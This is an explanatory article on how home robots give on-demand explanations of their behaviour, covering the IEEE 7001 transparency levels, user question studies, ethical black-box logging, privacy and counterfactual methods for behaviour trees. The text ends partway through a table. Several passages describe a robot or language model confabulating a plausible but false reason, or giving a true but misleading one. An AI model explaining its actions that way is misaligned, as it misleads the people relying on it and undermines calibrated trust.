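# How a robot can answer "why did you just do that?" for an untrained user, and when the answer deserves trust

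## What the question asks of a robot

Explainability in robotics is the study of how a robot can explain its behaviour to people. Part of the field serves engineers, who can read source code and error messages. Another part serves untrained users, who use or live with a robot but have had no instruction in how it works. These users usually want an explanation just after the robot has done something puzzling, and ask "why did you just do that?" An answer given at the user's request, shortly after the action, is called an on-demand explanation.

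A home robot's owner might tell it to fetch coffee from the kitchen and, when it doesn't move, ask why. Someone has plugged the robot into its charger, and charging disables navigation, the function that drives it from room to room. Nothing is broken, and unplugging the robot would solve the problem in seconds. But the owner doesn't know this, and the robot looks much like one that has crashed, misheard the request or lost its map of the house.

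People ask such questions in terms of what they saw. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, a system for explaining the behaviour of a home-assistance robot, contrast "Why did the robot not go to the kitchen" with "Why did pose estimation fail?" (pose estimation is the calculation of where something is and which way it faces). Users ask the first question because nobody has told them what parts the robot has, so the robot's software has to identify the responsible part. It has to settle which event the user means and what the user expected instead, consult a record of what the robot sensed and decided, find the condition that explains the difference, and put it into words.

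A root cause is a condition that, had it been different, would have led the robot to do something else. In the coffee case, that is the plug. Strictly speaking, the designers' rule against driving while charging is also a root cause, since without that rule the robot would have set off and dragged the cable behind it. A useful answer probably mentions both the plug, because the owner can remove it, and the rule, because the plug doesn't explain the robot's behavior without it.

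### True answers and convincing answers

The robot might say "I'm plugged into my charger, and I can't drive while I'm charging," which is what a well-informed engineer would say in its place. It might say "The navigation action returned a failure," which is also true, but the owner learns little from it. Or it might say "Something was blocking the kitchen door," which is false, although it is clear and specific and describes something that does happen to robots.

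A subtler case is "My battery is low". If the battery were at 30 per cent, the answer would be true but still wrong as an explanation, because the battery level did not keep the robot in place. An owner who believed it would wait for a full charge, ask for coffee again, and find that the robot, still plugged in, stayed put.

An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the action. It is plausible if the listener finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The charger answer is both, while the blocked-door answer is only plausible. The owner can directly judge only plausibility, and can't tell the false answer from the true one without walking to the kitchen to look at the door. A designer who improves the robot's answers by asking owners how satisfied they are could therefore end up with answers that sound better but are no more accurate.

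Both sentences are also post-hoc explanations, meaning that the robot composes them after the action, by whatever method. An on-demand answer is nearly always post-hoc because the question comes after the event. This is not a fault in itself, since a post-hoc answer can be correct, as when a program reads out the charging status from a log.

If the program that composes the answer has no access to the cause but produces an answer anyway, it is confabulating. The term comes from the study of human patients and means giving a sincere-sounding account of causes that the speaker has no access to. A liar, by contrast, knows the truth and hides it. Applied to a robot, "sincere-sounding" describes how the answer strikes the listener and implies nothing about a mind behind it. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, could write the sentence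 about the blocked door from general facts about robots and kitchens, without any information about this robot on this morning. The robot could instead abstain, telling the owner that it does not know why it acted. An owner might find that less satisfying than the blocked door, but it would be the better answer.

The owner ultimately needs calibrated trust, which means relying on the robot when it is right and not when it is wrong. A false answer about coffee does little harm, because it only sends someone to clear a doorway that is already clear. The habit of believing the robot matters more when it explains why it skipped a dose of medicine.

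### What the IEEE standard requires

The closest thing to an official specification of the "why" question is standard 7001 from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body. It covers the transparency of autonomous systems, including care robots, robot toys, chatbots and loan software. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who drafted it, explain in *IEEE P7001* that they wanted to make transparency something an assessor could test. They divided the people affected into five groups (users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses) and wrote a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each. The investigators' scale covers data logging, while the users' scale includes, at level 3, the question from the coffee case.

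The table in the drafters' paper abbreviates a draft and covers only robots, so the later wording is worth checking. IEEE's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021) is dated 8 December 2021 and was published on 4 March 2022, according to IEEE (2022). In *Mind The Gap*, a study of what designers make of the standard, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) quote the August 2021 draft and report that the published text contains no significant changes relevant to their work. The comparison below paraphrases the levels for users.

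| Level | Winfield and colleagues, robots only | August 2021 draft, from Schor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Little or no transparency |
| 1 | A user manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Accessible information, with scenarios and general operating principles |
| 2 | The manual in the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material |
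| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the previous action in spoken or displayed text | A function for getting a short, immediate explanation of the latest activity |
| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | A function for getting a short, immediate explanation of activity in a given situation |
| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

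The levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer may supply the simulation in place of the manual, and a robot could in principle have the "why" function and no manual at all. Level 4 covers questions about what the robot would do in a hypothetical situation. Winfield and colleagues imagine someone asking a care robot what it would do if the user fell down, to learn in advance what to expect from it. They wrote the higher levels to challenge designers, and in 2021 they considered levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics.

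Both versions of level 3 refer to something the robot did, either its "previous action" or its latest activity. In the coffee case the robot did nothing. Its last action may have been answering a question about the weather an hour earlier, and a function that follows level 3 literally could explain that instead. Much of what puzzles people about robots is probably something that failed to happen, and "why did you just do that?" does not quite fit those cases.

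The standard's definition of transparency is more demanding than its table. The drafters' paper defines transparency as the transfer of information from the system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be "honest", relate to the causes of an action, decision or behaviour, and have a form and level of detail that are meaningful to that person. The drafters add that "honest" rules out anything false or deceptive. The August 2021 draft replaces "honest" with "truthful" and also warns against disclosures that are technically true but framed so that people misunderstand them. "My battery is low" would be such a disclosure. Together, these clauses come close to requiring a faithful explanation that an untrained person can follow.

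The compliance test is much less demanding. Winfield and colleagues describe it as checking, for every level, whether the required property is demonstrably present. At level 3, an assessor would ask the robot why it did something and see whether it gives an explanation. A robot that always said a door was blocked would pass, whether or not that was true.

In principle, such a robot seems to fail anyway, because a false answer does not count as transparency under the definition. But level 3, as the drafters present it, does not specify how many cases to try, how to establish the true cause for comparison, or what share of answers must be correct. An assessor would have to invent all of this to enforce the word "honest". A test for presence also does not measure whether the owner understood the answer or relied on the robot more sensibly afterwards.

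The drafters' worked examples show how easy the test can be to pass. They assess a fictional internet-connected teddy bear, RoboTED, at levels 1 and 2 for users because it has a manual and an online visual guide. They also specify a fictional vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes, and decide that it does not need the "why" function because it has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. This is reasonable up to a point, but a user who told the vacuum cleaner to clean and saw it stay on its dock would ask exactly the coffee question. A system complies if it meets level 1 for a single group, and Winfield and colleagues caution that saying only that a system complies would mislead.

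Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 designers and interviewed 22, some of whom also saw the gap. One interviewee, a software engineer with 30 years' experience, discussed a scenario about loan applications and imagined a malicious colleague implementing the specification to the letter. If there were three or four reasons for refusing a loan, that colleague could give the applicant the most offensive one. Another interviewee asked which granularity to choose for level 3, and two thought the level too abstract. Only 10 of the 40 designers surveyed said they were likely to provide such a function. Of the 31 who judged its difficulty, 11 called it easy and 11 called it hard.

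Most of these people worked for technology companies on software products, and the interviews covered content moderation and credit scoring, so the figures are weak evidence about robotics. But the complaint about granularity applies to robots too. "Navigation is off", "I'm charging" and "someone plugged me in at nine" are all true of the coffee robot, and level 3 doesn't help a designer choose among them.

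The drafters had a deeper worry about explanation itself. Winfield and colleagues report a discussion of whether a system should supply plain information, such as a log, or information in context, such as an explanation. To put information in context, the system has to interpret what is happening, and the interpretation can introduce biases or errors. A log entry that records the charger as connected adds no such interpretation, but the owner cannot read the log. Making the record useful to an untrained person therefore also makes it possible to introduce a falsehood. Winfield and colleagues mention over-confidence as well, citing a study in which explanations made people too confident in a model. That finding is in tension with their own reason for wanting explanations, which is to both build and calibrate the user's confidence, whereas a plausible falsehood only builds it.

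A more recent scale, also with levels from 0 to 5, similarly focuses on what a system can do. It comes from *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of research on systems that explain themselves. At level 1 an explanation is available while the system runs. At level 2 the system recognises by itself that some behaviour needs explaining and offers the explanation unprompted, so the coffee robot would mention its charger before anyone asked. At level 4 it can adapt or expand the explanation in response to questions. No approach in the review got past level 2, and according to the review, even a system at the top level would be far from omniscient.

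### Products on sale and legal duties

At least one voice assistant has a function of this sort. Amazon announced "Alexa, why did you do that?" on 25 September 2019, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon makes Alexa more transparent with ‘Tell me what you heard’ feature*, and Pocket-lint reported that it reached the UK after launching in the US. Amazon's help page, *Ask Alexa to Tell You Why Something Just Happened*, which was still up in May 2026, says Alexa will give a short explanation covering recent voice requests, Bluetooth connections and routine triggers. According to a reviewer in T3's *This Alexa skill has made me less confused and scared*, Alexa typically says it thought it heard a question about something, then offers to repeat what it heard. This modest answer is probably faithful when a misheard request caused the odd behaviour. The coffee robot's problem is far harder, because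 the cause may lie in any of several parts. It is unclear whether the command works in Alexa+, Amazon's newer assistant. Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History* notes that at least one other voice command, for deleting recordings, does not. There is no good evidence on whether home robots on sale in 2026 have a similar function. The robot that Love and colleagues used, a TIAGo, is a research platform.

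No binding rule seems to require a home robot to answer the question. The IEEE standard is voluntary. The General Data Protection Regulation, the data-protection law of the EU and (in its own version) the UK, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them, as Cutter's *Explain Yourself* summarises it, but a robot's staying on its charger is unlikely to count as such a decision. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also gives a right to explanation, but only for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems. The organisation owes that explanation, and the right does not cover a robot's refusal to fetch coffee. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 comes closer. It requires, where relevant, that machines with self-evolving behaviour be designed to communicate their planned actions,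 and the reasons for them, to operators in a comprehensible way. But that duty covers what a machine is about to do, so it gives an owner no right to an explanation afterwards.

### Two ways of building the robot

How hard the question is depends a good deal on how the robot works inside, which the owner cannot see. Many robots consist of separate modules, each a piece of software with its own job. The TIAGo in the study by Love and colleagues had modules for driving between rooms, speaking, asking people for help and recommending pizza recipes. It also had a planner that turned a request into a sequence of these skills, and it kept a record of whether each had succeeded. In such a robot, the request for coffee becomes a plan whose first step is to drive to the kitchen. When that step fails, an explanation program can start looking there. It still has to trace the failure back one more step,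 to the charger, because "navigation failed" only restates what the owner saw.

Other robots run on one learned model. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Engineers train it on examples instead of programming each step. Love and colleagues describe this end-to-end design as a single black box between the sensors and something close to the final motor signals. They note that the signals passing between modules, such as a planned path, also help people understand what a robot is doing. A single model might have no such signals and no internal part labeled "route" or "charging".

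In the coffee case, such a robot might be unable to explain reliably why it stayed where it was. Suppose the rule against driving while charging is built into the electronics of the wheeled base, outside the model. The model might then issue correct commands to drive to the kitchen, but the base would not carry them out. If the model receives only camera images and the owner's words, it does not receive the charger's status. Its answer would be a guess, perhaps a correct one if the cable happened to be in view.

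## Understanding the question and keeping the record

To explain why it stayed on its charger, a robot has to work out what its owner is asking and have a record of the facts that answer the question. Designers must decide in advance what the robot will record, because it can't recover a reading it has discarded. To decide that, they need some idea of what people will ask.

### What people ask robots

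For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025, revised 2026), Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant received a random selection from 15 videos and 7 written scenarios. The videos, averaging about 35 seconds, showed robots folding laundry, clearing up a kitchen or feeding a cat. The written scenarios described what a robot had done while its owner was out. Participants wrote two questions about the behaviour they had just seen or read about, and two more that they thought such a robot should be able to answer. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was to them that a robot could answer each question.

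The researchers sorted the questions into 12 categories. The largest group, 21.4 per cent, were about details of what the robot did, such as "What kind of ingredients did you put in the salad?" Questions about the robot's abilities came next, at 12.6 per cent. Why-questions, which most research on explainable robots focuses on, made up only 9.8 per cent.

Participants did not rate their why-questions as especially important either, giving them an average of 3.58 out of 5. This was the second-lowest score, just above questions about the robot's feelings and beliefs. Questions about what the robot would do in a hypothetical difficulty and how it makes sure it acts correctly scored highest, at 4.01. The gap is statistically reliable but less than half a point. No category averaged below 3.5, so people apparently wanted answers to nearly everything they had thought of asking.

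Novices asked more about plain facts. The 76 participants who reported little experience with robots devoted 23.3 per cent of their questions to execution details, compared with 15.7 per cent for the other 24. Questions about the surroundings, such as whether any food had expired, made up 9.8 per cent of the novices' questions and 3.1 per cent of the more experienced group's. The more experienced group asked more about potential problems and how the robot made its decisions. These differences are suggestive at best, because that group had only 24 people.

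The percentages depend heavily on what participants saw. Execution details accounted for 36 per cent of the questions about written reports and 16 per cent of those about videos, presumably because a video already shows the details. The instructions also matter, because everyone had to ask questions even if nothing had puzzled them, and the request for questions beyond the scene probably encouraged some of those about abilities.

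A more serious limitation here is that the videos mostly showed robots working smoothly. Some of the written reports included a mishap, such as a broken plate, but Wachowiak and colleagues list robot errors and breaches of social norms among the things they would like to add. Only 26 of the 1,893 questions asked why a robot had failed or been unable to do something, as the coffee question does. None of the participants was asking about a robot they lived with, and each saw a given robot do a given task only once. An owner in their third month with a robot would probably ask less about what it can do and more about why it acted differently that day.

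### When people want to know why

An earlier study with the same first author, *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), did include failures. Its 186 participants watched 16 videos covering seven types of situation, from successful interactions to errors and cases in which the robot was unable to do something, and indicated whether and how the robot should communicate afterwards. Explaining why was among the two highest-rated responses in every situation except when the robot had behaved normally and succeeded. Alternatives such as apologising or asking for help suited far fewer situations.

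The two results are compatible. People who watch a robot fold a shirt without trouble have little reason to ask why, and the why-questions they do ask are often idle. After an error, they want to know the cause. If a designer took the 9.8 per cent as a measure of demand and left out the "why" function, owners would not have it when they need it.

*Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), a study of how people receive machine-written justifications for actions, found that people asked why after unexpected behaviour that was not a failure, as well as after failures. Participants wanted to fix or reprogram the robot after a failure, but after a surprise they wanted to understand how it saw the situation. The same question can therefore call for different answers. An owner whose robot has stalled needs to know about the plug, while one whose robot took an odd route and arrived safely may only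 want to know what it was avoiding.

A robot may also need to explain why it did nothing. *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) reports an online experiment in which 372 people watched a Baxter, a two-armed robot, fail to hand over a cup. The cup was slightly out of reach, but the participants did not know this. The researchers varied how the robot moved its arm and whether it shook its head. People thought the robot should explain itself in every condition, but what they wanted explained varied. They wanted to know why it had disobeyed if it shook its head without moving its arm, and about its previous behaviour if it did nothing at all. An explanation program for the coffee robot should therefore cover events before the request, perhaps going back to when someone plugged the robot in.

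### Finding the event behind "that"

A person who asks "Why did you do that?" doesn't name the action they mean. *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (2020), which describes a robot that uses logical reasoning to explain its decisions, gives the example of a robot that has picked something up twice, where it is unclear which occasion the person means. The paper leaves this problem to future research.

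Work on commands is more advanced. In *Take That for Me* (2025), a robot receives an instruction containing a word like "that" and tries to identify the object. If it can't, a large language model writes a clarifying question for the user. The same fallback would work for explanations: "Do you mean when I opened the dishwasher, or when I put the cup down?" But an action is over by the time the user asks about it, so the user can't point at it as they usually could at an object, and the software can only look for it in the record.

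Surprise is probably a better guide than recency to which action the user means. The most recent action is often the wrong one, as it would be if the coffee robot had just given a weather report. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people from universities about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things. In one scenario, the user asks the robot to clear cups from a table into the dishwasher. The robot is standing near the table but first goes to open the dishwasher, because it can't do so with its hands full. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

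Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. If the statistical model used the ratings on their original scale, its results imply that about 42 per cent of people who were not at all surprised wanted an explanation, rising to 71 per cent at the next point and 89 per cent at the middle of the scale. These figures are rough because the analysis used 120 responses from 33 people and seems to have treated them as independent, and because the researchers chose the action in every scenario for being unexpected.

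The robots in the title are belief-desire-intention robots, whose software explicitly stores their beliefs about the world, their goals and the plans they have committed to. To predict surprise, Wang and colleagues add a crude model of the user. For each action, the software keeps a set of actions that the user would expect next. The set for opening a door, for example, might contain going through it. If the robot's next action is not in the set, the software marks it as needing an explanation and adds it to the set, so the same sequence no longer counts as a surprise. Designers can fill the sets in advance with common pairs of actions. They can also keep separate sets for each user, since someone who ordered the kitchen cleaned will expect the robot to go there, while others in the household may not.

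Wang and colleagues use this to decide when the robot should volunteer an explanation. An on-demand system could apply the same test to past actions. When the owner asks about "that", the software would search the recent record for the last action outside the expected set and treat it as the one the owner means. This would pick out the trip to the dishwasher even if the robot had since loaded two cups.

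This method would not work for the coffee robot because it compares each action with the previous one, and when the robot doesn't move, there is no action to compare. The software would need a different kind of expectation, one with a time limit, such as that the robot should start driving within ten seconds of a request for coffee. The method also assumes that a user has learned a sequence once the robot has performed it, although the user may have been in another room.

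### Finding the contrast

Once the software has identified the event, it still needs to work out what alternative the questioner has in mind. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021), a survey of the field, describes a why-question as arising when the plan the user believes the robot is following differs from the one the user would have expected. Both plans are in the user's head, so the robot can only estimate the expected plan, compare it with its own, and try to explain the difference.

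People sometimes state the contrast they have in mind. "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?" leaves little doubt about what needs explaining. But only 28 per cent of the why-questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected did this. "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" is more typical. The questioner may have expected the eggs to go on the counter, or may wonder why the robot put away the eggs and left the butter out. The reason for refrigerating eggs answers the first question but not the second. In speech, people often signal the difference by stressing one word, but a program that converts speech to plain text loses the stress.

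Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that when a question leaves out the alternative the user had in mind, the robot should infer it from the options it had. If someone asks why it chose an orange for a lunchbox, it could check what other fruit was on the table. This is a sensible first guess, but the user may have been thinking of something that wasn't among the robot's options, such as a biscuit.

Working out which alternative the user has in mind is probably worth the effort. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) generated explanations of why a robot took one action instead of another and tested them on 100 people online. The explanations increased people's understanding and trust and reduced their mental effort. If the software has to guess the alternative, it can include the guess in its answer: "I put the eggs in the fridge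 rather than on the counter because they keep longer there." A user who meant something else can then correct the guess, without having to answer a clarifying question every time.

### Questions that assume something false

Another question from the dataset, "Why did you bump into the bed?", assumes that the robot hit the bed, but the dog may have moved it, or the noise may have come from next door. If there was no collision, a language model that answers the question as worded will tend to supply a reason for one anyway, and the owner will wrongly believe both that the robot hit the bed and that it did so for that reason.

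The robot should break the question into its factual claims and check each against the record before looking for a cause. The question about the milk contains three: that the robot threw it away, that it did so immediately, and that it did not ask first. If the record contains a spoken request that nobody answered, the robot should say that it asked and heard no reply. It should be more cautious when entries are missing. A robot without a contact sensor on its left side has no record of bumps there, so "I have no record of touching the bed" is a better reply than "I didn't touch it."

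Some questions make assumptions about the robot itself. Thirty-eight questions in the dataset were about emotions, such as "Did you enjoy the task?" No log entry would make "yes" a faithful answer. Wachowiak and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute survey in which 61 per cent of participants thought it wrong for a chatbot to express emotions and 19 per cent found it acceptable. A question may also be an indirect request for action. Someone who asks "Are you not afraid the plate will fall from the kitchen counter?" could want the robot's assessment, but may well just want it to move the plate.

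### What the robot has to record

Different types of question need different data to answer. The table below lists the 12 categories in the dataset, with the share and an example of each. Wachowiak and colleagues discuss the data needed for questions about abilities, performance and surroundings. The remaining entries in the last column are inferred from the questions themselves.

| Type of question | Share | Example | Data needed |
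|---|---|---|---|
| Execution details | 21.4% | "Did you power off the washing machine?" | Each action, with its time, place, objects and outcome |
| Abilities | 12.6% | "Can you do that faster?" | A list of abilities, or a model that predicts which tasks will succeed |
| Assessment of the task | 10.7% | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" | Results of checks, the robot's usual performance, what the user expected |
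| Why | 9.8% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" | The chosen option, the conditions that selected it, the rejected options |
| Surroundings | 8.1% | "What items do we have to make a meal?" | Objects observed, their condition, when the robot last saw them |
| Time | 6.5% | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" | Start and end times |
| How the robot knew | 6.4% | "How did the robot know the right time to feed the cat?" | The source of each fact: a sensor, an instruction, a default setting or training |
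| Mental state | 6.2% | "What tasks do you believe is part of cleaning the room?" | The robot's stored description of the task |
| Potential issues | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" | Safety rules and recovery routines, or a simulation |
| How the robot decided | 5.4% | "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" | The selection procedure and the values it used |
| Future actions | 4.3% | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" | The current plan and outstanding tasks |
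| Technical details | 2.7% | "Are other humans able to give you tasks?" | Settings, battery and charger status, who or what has control |

The why row demands the most from a log, because the log must record things that did not happen. A robot that logs only its actions will record putting the eggs in the fridge but not rejecting the counter. Its reasons for rejecting the counter may have been in memory for only a few milliseconds. In the coffee case, the decisive event is a check that found the charger connected and blocked the drive command. Unless the software logs that check when it happens, a later program has to reconstruct it or invent an explanation.

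Han and Norton (2019) point out in *Towards A Robot Explanation System* that ordinary software logs are hard to search because they are unstructured and do not link related entries. Saving everything isn't practical either. They cite 0.1 gigabytes a minute for HERB, a research robot, or 144 gigabytes for a day of continuous running. If new data replaces old when the disk is full, important entries are lost along with the rest. It is better to select what to keep and to store linked summaries at several levels of detail. In their example, a robot fails to pick up an object because its software can't find a workable arm movement. The stored reason for an expert is "No valid inverse kinematics solution was found", and a bystander gets "I could not reach the object." Because the entries are linked, the bystander can ask for the technical reason.

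### From decisions to reasons

The IEEE standard's scale for accident investigators sets out what a robot should record. Each level includes those below it. The middle column paraphrases the version for robots that the standard's drafters, Winfield and colleagues, published in 2021. The last column applies it to the coffee robot.

| Level | Requirement | What the coffee robot's record would contain |
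|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that captures and replays the situation around the robot | Video of the living room |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs | The request, the charger reading, no wheel movement |
| 3 | A log that follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions | Also the decision not to drive |
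| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | Also "charger connected, driving disabled" |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log | The same entries on a timeline |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for explanation, because at level 4 the log includes the reason for a decision. At level 3, an investigator can see that the robot declined to drive, that it was on its charger and that its battery was at 30 per cent. Either condition could explain the decision. An engineer who knows the rules could probably work out which one did, but anyone else would have to guess.

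This holds only if the part of the program that made the decision also wrote the entry. If a separate routine fills in a likely reason afterwards from the sensor readings, the log contains a post-hoc explanation that looks like a record, and anything that relies on the log will treat a guess as a record. Winfield and colleagues note that logging reasons requires access to the control system's internal processes, which a robot's programming interface doesn't normally provide. An outside company could therefore add a recorder for levels 1 and 2 quite easily, but would generally need the manufacturer's cooperation for level 4.

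The standard does not link the two scales. A manufacturer can claim level 3 for users, the "why did you just do that?" function, without reaching any level for investigators. In the drafters' examples, the robot teddy bear reaches level 2 for investigators, and the hospital vacuum cleaner needs only level 3, which does not include logged reasons. Omitting the reasons seems defensible for a machine whose rules fit on a page. But in a home robot with dozens of skills, a "why" function without a level 4 log would rely on inference.

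### The ethical black box

No general standard for robot logs existed when the drafters wrote level 3 in 2021. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka had already argued in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that robots should carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, continuously storing sensor data and relevant internal states. They wanted it mainly to establish how a robot had caused an accident and who was responsible. They called it "ethical" because they thought it would be irresponsible to put social robots into use without one. The project that followed built and tested versions for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

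Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) then published a first draft of an open standard, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, and asked for comments. They list answering "Why did you just do that?" among its uses. Under the draft, the box stores a fixed number of time-stamped records and, once full, overwrites the oldest with each new one. By default, it samples motor positions and short-range sensors every two seconds and camera images every ten seconds, and it records commands as they occur.

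The draft has a field for a decision and the reason for it. In the worked example, a wheeled robot logs a left turn with the reason "obstacle detected". The same record contains readings from eight infrared sensors, with the sixth and seventh well above the others. A reader can therefore check the stated reason against the readings, which is a considerable advantage over having the reason alone.

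But the fields for decisions, motors, sensors, camera and battery are all optional, and a robot that records a decision may leave the reason blank. A record needs only the time and some bookkeeping to satisfy the draft. The standard fields include battery level but not charger status, which a manufacturer would have to add in a custom field. A coffee robot that used only the standard fields would therefore record its low battery but nothing about the plug. An explanation program working from that record would wrongly answer, "My battery is low."

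Sampling at intervals also leaves gaps. If the robot records readings every two seconds, a child who steps in front of it for one second may not appear in the log. For explanation, it makes more sense to also save the relevant readings whenever the robot makes a decision.

Data should flow only from the robot to the box, so that the box can't affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a robot breaks this rule when it consults its box to answer a question. A separate program that reads a copy of the record and talks to the user, without sending anything to the control system, would probably preserve most of the rule's benefit.

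### Privacy in the household

A record detailed enough to explain a home robot's behaviour also records the people who live with it. The draft for the black box has fields for camera images, sound clips and the text of spoken commands. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) planned a mock investigation of an accident in which an assisted-living robot fails to call for help after an elderly woman collapses. They expected to need data that included video, voice recordings and readings from household sensors about the woman's location and condition. An investigator would want all of this data, but the woman might not want a machine to collect it every day in case of an accident.

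A robot's explanations can leak private information even when its log stays locked. The IEEE drafters, Winfield and colleagues, list privacy among the principles that conflict with transparency, and note that some of the teddy bear's explanations might reveal personal details about the child who owned it. Even an ordinary answer like "I didn't vacuum the bedroom because someone was asleep" can be faithful and clear but harmful if the wrong person hears it. The software therefore has to base its answer on who is asking as well as on the question, and may have to tell a visitor only "I couldn't go in there at the time."

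Designers can remove part of the conflict by logging reasons instead of raw recordings. The coffee explanation needs four short entries, none of which requires a camera: the request, the charger status, the blocked command and the rule that blocked it. The drafters' vacuum cleaner logs its high-level decisions but no personal data, which shows that the two aims can coexist in a simple machine. Han and Norton describe databases that automatically delete entries after a set time, so a household could keep images for an hour and decisions for a month.

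This doesn't work for every question. If the robot threw away the milk because it misread the date, the log will contain "milk expired" as the reason, but nobody can check that reason once the image is gone. Households will reasonably differ on how much of this checking they are willing to give up, so it would be better to let them choose how long to keep images than to fix one period for everyone.

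### When a person was driving

Sometimes the answer to "why did you do that?" is that a person operating the robot made the decision. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, for all of a task or only for the parts that its software can't manage. Someone in the room may have no way of telling that a person is in control.

The question dataset illustrates this. Wachowiak and colleagues took their videos from public demonstrations, dated 2025 or earlier, by organisations including Physical Intelligence, Figure and 1X. They note that the demonstrations were either teleoperated or run by the robots' own software, and that they may have cropped out human operators when editing the clips. So some participants who asked how a robot knew or decided something may have been asking about what a person they couldn't see knew or decided. Questions about who has control came up within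 the smallest of the 12 categories, and might have been more common if the clips had shown any operators.

The published standards deal mainly with people mistaking an autonomous system for something else. At level 1 for the general public, the IEEE standard requires that this mistake be unlikely and that the system identify itself as autonomous. A teleoperated robot that identified itself this way would mislead people into thinking it was autonomous. The draft for the black box has a field for the robot's "operator", but the example entry is the laboratory that runs the robot, and the field is part of a general description of the machine, not its moment-by-moment record. The motor fields record the position demanded and the position reached, but not whether the demand came from the robot's software or from a person with a controller.

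A usable log would record who or what was in control at each moment, which commands the operator sent, and where the software altered them. Control is often shared. The operator may choose the cup while the software closes the gripper, or the operator may push the robot forward while a safety rule holds it back. If a remote operator had tried to fetch the coffee, the full answer would be "A person was driving me, but I can't move while I'm charging." Leaving out the operator would hide something the owner has a strong reason to know, since a person who drives a robot through a home can usually see into it.

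When a remote operator chose the action, the log can show that a person turned the robot towards the bedroom at 10:42, but not why. The operator could note a reason at the time, or the company could ask afterwards, though the operator may misremember or tidy up their motives. Until one of them does, the robot should answer, "A remote operator was controlling me, and I don't know their reason." An invented reason would hide from the owner that a stranger had made the decision.

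## Finding the cause in a robot built from separate modules

Even with a clear question and a good record of the event, the robot's software has to work out which condition caused the action. In a modular robot, the cause may be in any of several programs, written by different people and keeping different kinds of log. Engineers have tried several methods of finding it, which tend to fail in different ways.

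### Following a failure through a behaviour tree

Many robots choose what to do next with a behaviour tree, a branching program of checks and actions. The software runs through the tree from the top at regular intervals. Each check or action is a node that returns success, failure or "still running". Other nodes control the order in which these run. A sequence node runs the nodes below it from left to right and fails as soon as one of them fails. A fallback node succeeds as soon as one of the nodes below it succeeds, and fails only if they all fail.

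A tree for the coffee errand might be a sequence of four nodes: check that the charger is disconnected, drive to the kitchen, take the cup, drive back. To explain why the errand failed, a program starts at the top and keeps moving down to the node whose failure made the one above it fail, until it can go no lower. Here it ends at the charger check. The program needs only the tree and the recorded result of each node. It returns the name of one node, or of several if a fallback failed, because a fallback fails only after every option under it has failed.

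The program has to start at the top of the tree because a log contains many failures that didn't matter. For example, a tree might handle doors with a fallback, which checks whether the door is open and, if not, opens it. The log then records a failed check at every closed door, even though the robot opens the door and carries on.

This method's most common error is to report a symptom instead of the cause. If the designer left out the charger check, the lowest failed node is "drive to the kitchen", and the owner hears only that the robot couldn't drive to the kitchen.

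It also suits only some questions. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes an early explainer that answers "Why are you doing this?" by naming a node further up the tree. A robot on its way to the kitchen would say it was fetching coffee. But the explainer can't explain why a robot did *not* do something, which is what the coffee robot's owner wants to know.

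### Changing one condition at a time

Love, Andriella and Alenyà therefore built a program that answers questions of the form "why A and not B?" It uses a causal model, which is a diagram of variables with an arrow wherever one affects another, plus a rule for calculating each variable from those that affect it. The program derives much of the model from the behaviour tree. For every node, it creates a variable for whether the node ran and another for what it returned. For action nodes, it adds a third variable for the action chosen. Designers supply the rest of the model by specifying which readings each node uses or changes and how the readings affect one another.

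To explain why A happened instead of B, the program restores the values recorded at the moment the user asks about. It then changes one variable, recalculates everything that depends on it, and checks whether B would have happened. If so, the variable's real value is a reason for A. The program repeats this for every variable that could have influenced the outcome. If no single change leads to B, it tries changing two or more variables at once, up to a set limit. The result is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different.

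Suppose a robot can ask someone for help only if it has seen the person for at least 3 seconds, the person is within 4 metres, and the path to them is clear. It saw Maria for 2 seconds, she was 2.5 metres away, and the path to her was clear. The robot did not ask her for help, and its owner wants to know why.

| Change tried | Seen for | Distance | Path | Would the robot have asked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
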